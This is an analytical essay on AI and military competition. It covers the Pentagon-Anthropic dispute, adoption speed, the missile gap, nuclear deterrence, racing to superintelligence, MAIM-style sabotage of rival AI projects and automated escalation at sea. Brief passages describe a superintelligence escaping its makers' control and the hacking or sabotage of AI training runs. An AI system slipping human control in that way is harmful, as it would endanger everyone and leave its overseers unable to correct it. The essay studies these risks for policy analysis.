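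No single model leads for long, though the same few companies can stay ahead. Mozilla notes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". A lead has to be renewed every few months unless, as some fear, one grows into a lasting advantage. Scharre hopes that restricted releases could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to post liaisons inside the AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthroughs before they reach the public. Both proposals would give the armed forces more time, which helps only if they can use it.

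### Suppliers that can refuse

Governments owned the nuclear weapons programmes and everything they made. A private shipyard builds America's aircraft carriers, but the Navy is the only buyer and owns the finished ships. A company that sells a leading language model has many customers besides the Pentagon. It usually keeps control of the weights, updates the model when it likes and sets conditions on its use.

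A dispute over such conditions began in negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth called the company a danger to national security and formally declared it a supply chain risk, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

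The Pentagon relied on two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing national security work.

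Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

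Katsas's worry applies to AI models but not to warheads, because a company can change a model after the customer has come to depend on it. The Pentagon had come to depend on Claude to some degree. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the Maven system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

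OpenAI and Google DeepMind were willing to take Anthropic's place and signed contracts without its conditions, though both then faced criticism and resignations. Google had let a Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Because several suppliers are only months apart in capability, one company's refusal mainly delays the Pentagon.

Open-weight models are another solution, since no supplier can alter or withdraw a model that an army runs on its own machines. But the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, relying on Ergo, the best American one, would put the Pentagon about six months behind in general ability.

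### The capacity to adopt

Scharre thinks which armed force first adopts an AI tool matters more than which country first develops it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said that the important thing in most military revolutions was working out how best to use the new technology. His example in the 2026 essay is the aircraft carrier. Britain innovated with carriers first, but it put naval aviation under the Royal Air Force instead of the navy, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States.

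A country whose AI models trail the leader's can still give its troops better ones if its armed forces adopt new models faster. Suppose its models are L months behind, the leader's forces take A months to put a new model to use, and its own forces take B months. The leader's troops then use a model A months behind the best, while the follower's troops use one L + B months behind. The follower's troops have the better model whenever L + B is less than A. For example, if the lag is four months, a force that adopts in six months is ahead of one that takes a year.

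Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that how fast armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its financial cost and how much they must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons needed a great deal of money but, in Horowitz's account, comparatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers needed a lot of both, which is one reason so few navies have mastered them. An AI model that anyone can download seems to be the reverse of the nuclear case, because it is cheap to obtain but useful mainly to a force that changes how it works.

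Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes the argument about whole economies. He calls it the "innovation fallacy" to judge a country's prospects by its inventions when the benefits come from spreading them widely. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* applies this to the US Air Force, noting that states declined during past technological revolutions because of a failure "of diffusion", even where they still innovated.

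The Pentagon has quickly given its staff access to language models. Scharre reports that three million military and civilian staff can use them on its networks and that more than a million have done so. Changing how the military fights takes longer. Steckler sorts the obstacles to that change into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his test case.

| Bottleneck | An example from Steckler |
|---|---|
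| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for over a decade, even as units began leaving the drones at home |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds |
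| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone, the Global Hawk |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said that building drones in America costs 100 times as much, because of limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 and was not cleared for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis because of doubts about using it in combat |
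| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler thinks an all-out war with a military equal would remove most of these obstacles, but he warns that the changes might then come too late. Militaries need time to absorb even a proven weapon. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Steckler would keep some of the delay because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. He wants to modernise testing and human oversight instead of removing them.

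The paper draws on interviews and Steckler's own service, and it covers only American forces. Drones are also among the hardest cases for adoption. Steckler accepts that software-only tools are easier to build and spread, though he expects them to meet some of the same resistance. The paper explains why the American lead in models may be a smaller advantage than it appears, but it doesn't measure how fast China's armed forces adopt AI, so it can't show which side adopts it faster.

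### The physical arsenal

Several of Steckler's bottlenecks concern factories, batteries and pilots, which don't become easier to get when someone publishes a better model. These bottlenecks support the objection that people who contrast software with older weapons stress how easily algorithms spread and overlook what armies need to use them. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, by Scharre's count, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Chinese companies have more than 80% of the world's commercial drone market, and American makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.

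AI navigation software makes drones more effective, but an army still needs the drones. Steckler cites a 2025 study which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 150 of 1,000 drones would arrive without the software and about 750 with it. An army without the software would need 5,000 drones to get the same number through. The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300.

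Data and people are also scarce. The US Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce, and an Army project manager said in 2024 that Army data was scattered and unlabelled. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and its soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, argues from history that existential wars between technologically equal sides escalate until only large numbers of people can decide them.

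Compute is physical too. Scharre compares it to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China, even though Chinese companies can obtain models of similar ability.

The objection is right about drones and about any use of AI that ends in an explosion, but drones can still be upgraded much faster than warships. Rearming a class of warships takes years in dockyards, while an army can improve all the drones it already has with one new file, as long as the file runs on the chips they carry. The need for better chips may also fade. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier, though these chips are still too large and use too much power for a small drone.

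The objection is weakest in cyber operations, because the attacker needs no airframe, explosives or launch crew. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 per release, about the price of a cheap attack drone in Ukraine.

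## Hidden strength and the fear of a decisive lead

Analysts can download an open-weight model and test it, but they have to guess at the abilities of a model on a rival army's own network. American officials once had to guess the number of Soviet missiles in the same way. Their late-1957 forecasts for 1960 were at least 50 times too high, and they didn't settle the question until late 1961.

### The missile gap

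In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. In a new estimate, American analysts judged that Moscow was giving its missile tests "an extremely high priority" and might even be running a crash programme. An agency history, CIA (1975), treats that estimate as the start of the "missile gap" controversy, which grew out of the fear that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in ICBMs.

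The forecasts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the figures for 1961 from a declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department has published.

| Who estimated, and when | Date the figure refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
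| CIA, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 |
| Number actually deployed | End of 1960 | 2 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

At no point in these years did the United States have fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

Part of the error arose because, until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared these with what the United States planned to build. High estimates also suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the real number mattered little: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." According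 to one paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the agency did not know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and the Soviets did all they could to keep it from finding out.

Satellites supplied much of the correction. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of possible ICBM numbers, but only a mission in late 1961 proved that there were none in the unexplored parts of Siberia. Secret agents and intercepted communications also helped. By September 1961 analysts had identified three complexes under construction, with launch pads that closely resembled a pair at the Soviet test range. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, had eight launchers, and work on it had begun by autumn 1959. Analysts also worked out that the force was so small because the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy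 widely, and Moscow was waiting for a better one. The Air Force still insisted on an estimate of 50 launchers, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with so few.

By then the Kennedy administration had sped up its missile programme, which eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. In Richardson's equations, an exaggerated estimate of the rival's arms can turn a race that would have levelled off into one that never stops.

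### A satellite for software

Analysts could find missile sites because the sites were large, took about two years to build and looked familiar. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a launch pad, but the image doesn't show which model runs inside, how capable it is or whether the armed forces use it.

Even a developer's own staff may not know how capable their model is. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper on deterrence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that AI developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model can also become more capable after training, when engineers give it tools or refine it further. A spy who reads a company's internal messages may therefore find only uncertain estimates of what its models can do.

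The nearest thing to a satellite photograph is probably a stolen copy of the weights, because the thief can run the model and test it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Unlike the photographs of Yur'ya, a stolen copy also gives the thief the capability itself. But it doesn't show how the rival has connected the model to its sensors and weapons, which may matter more in a war than the model itself.

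Any estimate of a rival's AI capabilities soon goes out of date. The United States took four years to correct its mistaken belief in a missile gap. If the length of task that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, that length will grow more than 400-fold in four years.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer. AGI is roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the danger because competitors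 cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but governments that fear losing a race have good reasons to hide their capabilities.

### Showing or hiding a capability

A weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Revealing a secret capability may gain a government influence, but it also gives the rival a chance to develop a countermeasure. In a 2020 article on secret capabilities in the Cold War, Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that governments are more willing to reveal a capability if the rival would struggle to counter it, or if they have another way of doing the same job.

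By that reasoning, governments will reveal some AI capabilities and hide the rest. Suppose one country's AI finds a flaw in the software of a rival's air defences. To prove it, the country would have to identify the flaw, and the rival could then patch it, perhaps within days. A high score on a programming test is much safer to publish because it gives the rival nothing to patch. Rivals may therefore know a good deal about each other's general AI ability but very little about the specific exploits that would matter on the first day of a war.

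In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon explained how hidden strength can lead to a war that neither side wants. War is costly, so there is usually a way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 10. Each then expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40.

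Now suppose A secretly acquires AI that raises its chance of winning to 80%. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will accept nothing less in a deal. B still thinks the odds are even and insists on keeping 40, so it offers A at most 60 and they cannot reach a deal. A can announce that it has become stronger, but it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing, as Khrushchev was. Real proof would help B prepare.

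Fearon also described a route to war that involves no secrets. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year and a war would reduce each side's income by 10 a year. Both sides know that in a year A will have AI that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. B would then get 10 − 10 = 0 a year from fighting, so A could demand the whole territory. A can promise to be generous later, but nobody can enforce that promise once A is strong. The most A can reliably offer B is the full 100 for the one year before the shift. If B attacks today, it expects 40 a year, which exceeds that offer by the third year, when the total reaches 120. B therefore has a reason to attack even though it knows exactly how strong A is and will be.

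### What a rival's programme does to public opinion

Governments rarely let researchers experiment on their decisions, so most of the experimental evidence comes from the public. Earlier polls found that Americans widely opposed autonomous weapons, but those polls asked about the weapons in isolation. In 2016 Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments that added context. Respondents were significantly more willing to have the United States develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or non-state groups were developing them. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops. The public opposition that campaigners for a ban cite may therefore weaken once a rival starts building autonomous weapons.

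In 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested public support for attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They surveyed several hundred British adults and more than a thousand Americans, and varied whether the country was described as a democracy. When it was, support for a strike was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans and 13 points lower among the British. The same programme thus looks more threatening in some countries' hands than in others', which matters for the United States and China. Neither experiment shows what a president would do if he or she had an intelligence report and only a few hours to decide.

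### Submarines, mobile missiles and AI

A nuclear state would fear losing its second-strike capability more than any other shift in power. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this capability was already becoming less secure. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by concealing them in submarines and on trucks. More accurate warheads have made silos easier to destroy, and better sensors and faster data processing are making submarines and trucks easier to find. Lieber and Press noted that the US Navy had tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War more successfully than most people realised.

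AI could help find hidden launchers and submarines by sorting through more data than human analysts can handle. Software can search millions of satellite images for one launcher under a camouflage net, or pick out a submarine's faint hum from months of seabed recordings. It can also combine clues from several sensors when each clue would mean little by itself.

Fearon, writing thirty years after his article on the causes of war, doubts that even AGI would make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, on hardware that can fail, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. The table gives the chance of destroying every weapon in an arsenal if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

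| Weapons to destroy | 95% success against each | 99% against each | 99.9% against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

In practice, failures would not be independent, because one wrong assumption about how quiet a submarine is could make every attack on submarines fail. The attacker also has no good way to learn whether its success rate is 95% or 99.9%, and the table shows how much the outcome depends on that difference.

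The defender can also respond by building decoys, moving launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so searchers depend heavily on sound, which a submarine can avoid making. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if the oceans did become transparent, missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in which Geist argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be a problem no computer can solve in practice. Similarly, even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences.

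These arguments are strongest for large and varied arsenals like those of Russia and the United States. A state with ten weapons is in the top row of the table, where good tracking makes a real difference. North Korea is the usual example, and China's small fleet of missile submarines is probably more exposed than America's.

*Strategic Preemption* adds a formula for how large a prize would justify the gamble. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the probability that a first strike succeeds, D the damage if it fails and I the up-front cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth

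V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when π is 50%, which is more than the damage from a nuclear war. The figure falls to about 12 when π is 90% and about 2 when π is 99%. A credible threat of retaliation keeps π low and the threshold high, so anything that convinces leaders that π has risen is dangerous, even if they are wrong.

Fearon accepts that AI could raise π somewhat. He thinks a planned surprise attack would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The state that feels exposed would also build more weapons or change how it controls them, which is expensive and risky. A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, concludes that the winner of an AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it doesn't.

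### The argument against racing to superintelligence

Some American writers want the United States to win a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project. In reply, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing and examine what follows from them.

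One premise is that superintelligence gives the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It also requires a way around nuclear deterrence. The other premise is that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean, since otherwise they would have no reason to race.

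On these premises, a rival that sees the United States approaching superintelligence is in the position of Fearon's state B. It might attack data centres or chip factories before it is too late, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security could stop spies from copying the work and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid an attack: the rival doesn't grasp what is at stake, doesn't notice the project, or believes it can win the race. They think a project that size would be hard to hide, and that a race close enough to give the rival hope would leave no spare time for safety.

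Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers for a state that gets through safely. A system able to defeat every army on earth would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden jump that produces the military advantage would leave them little time to develop controls. If they kept control, a few people would hold overwhelming power over their own country, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

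They therefore reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example uses these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

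If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A therefore needs only a little trust in B, and checks on B's conduct could be far from perfect.

The result depends on the 2 in the table, the value of winning alone. An advocate of racing would put it much higher. At 9, A needs to be more than 50% sure that B will hold back. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or tyranny, so their case against racing depends on their estimate of those dangers. Fearon's chapter raises a different challenge. If no AI can get round nuclear deterrence, the decisive advantage doesn't exist, and neither the race nor an attack to stop it makes sense. Leaders who don't know or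 accept this argument could still race or attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same fear but expect threats of attack to prevent the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build superintelligence alone, and that since every power knows this, none can safely bid for dominance.

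Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises, for a scenario in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. The second is that China is willing to sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States gives way instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the earlier ones, or about 25% for all three.

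The case for China's fear rests on what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over all AI research and each generation designs the next. The two countries' models are only a few months apart, but how far ahead that puts the leader depends on how fast ability doubles. If it doubles every 5.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's models about 1.7 times as capable. If a recursion cut the doubling time to half a month, the same lead would make them 256 times as capable. Wildeford and Delaney answer that such a jump may not happen, that China could steal the model, and that hardened nuclear forces would still deter an attack. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time.

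China might then attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think leading AI projects are tempting targets because they need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, their security is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Delaney lists possible attacks in rising order of severity, from hacking a training run, through covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. China could start with the least severe and see how the United States reacts.

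History gives some reason to doubt that China would attack American AI projects. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. China would be attacking a state that can destroy it and whose 2018 nuclear policy, as Wildeford and Delaney read it, allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that even sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in his chapter that China might instead let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and count on putting the technology to better use.

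China would also need to know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so the United States could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. They note that nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice. MIRI's Abecassis thinks it might go too fast for that. He also argues that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

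The premise that America would back down may be the weakest. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, both sides sabotaged each other constantly and neither backed down. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed.

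Suppose superintelligence is worth V to the United States and sabotage stops the project with probability q. Giving up yields nothing, while carrying on yields an expected (1 − q)V, which is better unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter the United States, a successful attack must therefore do extra damage C, large enough that qC is greater than (1 − q)V. C has to exceed a quarter of V if sabotage works 80% of the time, and all of V if it works half the time. Damage on that scale means attacking much more than data centres, so the plan depends on the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

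Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a state's AI project. The state has to spend money and time protecting its data centres instead of on research, and it reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. They add that the risk of war comes from building superintelligence, and that MAIM would only help manage a danger that already exists. This is a fair answer to critics who offer no alternative, but MAIM would still depend on projects staying easy to sabotage, and their owners will want to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes.

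Mueller has since worked on the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare defences against whatever a rival's AI makes possible, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that expects to withstand a rival's lead has less reason to attack to prevent it, though these preparations could also look like a plan to keep racing while protected from attack.

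Abecassis would keep the threats but tie them to something a rival can observe. He suggests drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, long before anyone automates AI research. Governments would have more warning and less need to guess what a model can do, but they would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

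## Faster decisions and the risk of escalation

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has months or years to decide how to respond, while the crews of two warships that meet in a disputed strait may have about a minute. Navies want software because it can save part of that minute, but a fight could then begin before anyone with the authority to start one knows that something is wrong.

### Ninety seconds at sea

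Suppose a destroyer from navy A and a frigate from navy B are watching each other from 30 km apart. Both have automated defences that can detect, identify and shoot down an incoming missile. One of B's drones loses its radio link and flies towards the destroyer at 300 metres per second, 5 metres above the water. Many anti-ship missiles fly about that fast and that low. Because the Earth curves, a radar 18 metres above the sea can't detect the drone until it is about 27 km away. If the object is a missile, it will hit the destroyer about 90 seconds later.

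The crew has less than 90 seconds to decide. Suppose the ship's computer needs 20 seconds of radar readings to classify the object, and the crew wants to stop any missile at least 6 km away. The object will get that close 70 seconds after detection. An interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it, so the destroyer has to fire by second 60. That leaves the officer in charge 40 seconds after the classification to decide whether to fire.

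| Seconds since detection | What happens | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's radar picks up the drone | Very little, because nobody knows what it is |
| 20 | A's computer classifies it as a probable missile | A's officer has 40 seconds to radio the frigate, look for other signs of an attack or hold fire |
| 60 | A fires an interceptor | B's officers have 5 seconds to override their own software |
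| 65 | B's software, which detected the launch, fires two missiles at the destroyer | A's captain has 70 seconds to prepare a defence |
| 70 | The interceptor destroys the drone | B could radio an explanation, but its missiles are already in the air |
| 135 | A has to fire at B's missiles by now | A's captain can defend the ship without attacking the frigate |
| 165 | Any missile that gets through hits the destroyer | The two governments can decide whether to go on fighting |

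B lost only a drone to A's mistake. The mistake led to a battle because B had allowed its software to return fire at any launch. Defending a ship and shooting back are separate decisions, and only the decision to defend has to be made within a minute or so. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre notes that speed already forces armed forces to automate the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. He worries that machine control could spread from there to broader areas of war.

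A faster object would eliminate even A's 40 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it would hit the destroyer after 30 seconds, and the crew would have to fire by about second 13, before the computer had finished classifying it. A could buy a faster computer, or it could let its ships fire on less evidence, which would be cheaper but cause more mistakes.

*Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) traces the likely path of a missile warning over the Korean Peninsula, from sensors on the ground and in space, through automated processing and the merging of data from several sensors, to the command network and finally a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere, so an ambiguous reading could have been planted.

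### The cost of waiting

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or escalating. Here it depends on what each captain expects to lose by waiting. Suppose a captain's loss is 100 from being hit first, 40 from starting the fight, and zero from a peaceful end. If the captain thinks the other ship will fire with probability p, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so firing first is the better choice only when p is above 40%.

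Faster weapons change these numbers. If a quick first salvo would leave the other ship unable to fight back, the loss from being hit first might be 200, and the threshold falls to 20%. Each captain also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so p rises as the threshold falls. But automation can also raise the threshold. A defence that reliably stops incoming missiles might reduce the loss from being hit first to 50, which would put the threshold at 80% and give both captains a good reason to wait.

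Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), expects the harmful effects to dominate between the United States and Russia. A state facing weapons that can act at machine speed would fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. Political leaders would have less time to exchange messages. If one side slowed its attacks to signal that it was ready to talk, software written to exploit every tactical opening could respond to the lull by advancing.

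In Laird's most worrying scenario, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons around 2030 against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic states. NATO would regard this as conventional warfare. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to destroy those forces, and might use nuclear weapons while it still could. Ordinary precision missiles could cause the same misunderstanding, but autonomous swarms would make it worse, mainly by destroying more targets in less time.

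### The competition in speed

Scharre describes how states could end up with this kind of automation even if none of them wanted it. He quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre thinks people and machines working together would make the best decisions. But a military that keeps people involved may still lose to one that doesn't, so each side automates a little more to keep up.

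Suppose officers in two navies take 40 seconds to check each alarm and catch nine false alarms out of ten. One navy cuts the check to 10 seconds so that it can shoot first, and its officers then catch only six in ten. Once the other navy does the same, neither shoots first more often than before, but both act on four false alarms in ten instead of one. Scharre compares this to biological arms races, in which predators and prey both become faster and neither gains on the other. Some Chinese scholars call the possible end point a battlefield "singularity", at which combat moves too fast for people to follow.

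His example from outside warfare is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within milliseconds. Firms adopted it to beat one another to a trade, and it has contributed to flash crashes, in which prices drop or jump suddenly. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "flash wars" among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI.

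A market regulator can make every trader accept circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. In the 2010 crash, a five-second automatic pause on a Chicago futures exchange was enough for prices to steady. Nobody can impose a pause on two navies, so, as Scharre points out, the states would have to arrange it themselves. A missile strike also cannot be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices after the 2010 crash.

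The comparison with automated stock trading also exaggerates the danger in one respect. Trading programs can complete thousands of deals before a person notices the first. Ships, aircraft and missiles have to cross physical distances, so a clash between them takes minutes or hours to spread, and people can intervene in that time. Attacks on computer networks are closer to stock trading, because neither the attack nor the response has to travel far.

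### People playing with autonomous weapons

Researchers use war games, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, to study how a crisis might unfold. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game with AI and autonomous systems on the battlefield. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert.

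Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They called their report exploratory and recommended more games. A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen with other players or rules.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited a much larger group of 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia boats met an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used it and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the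 Chinese crews, and they advised on what to do next.

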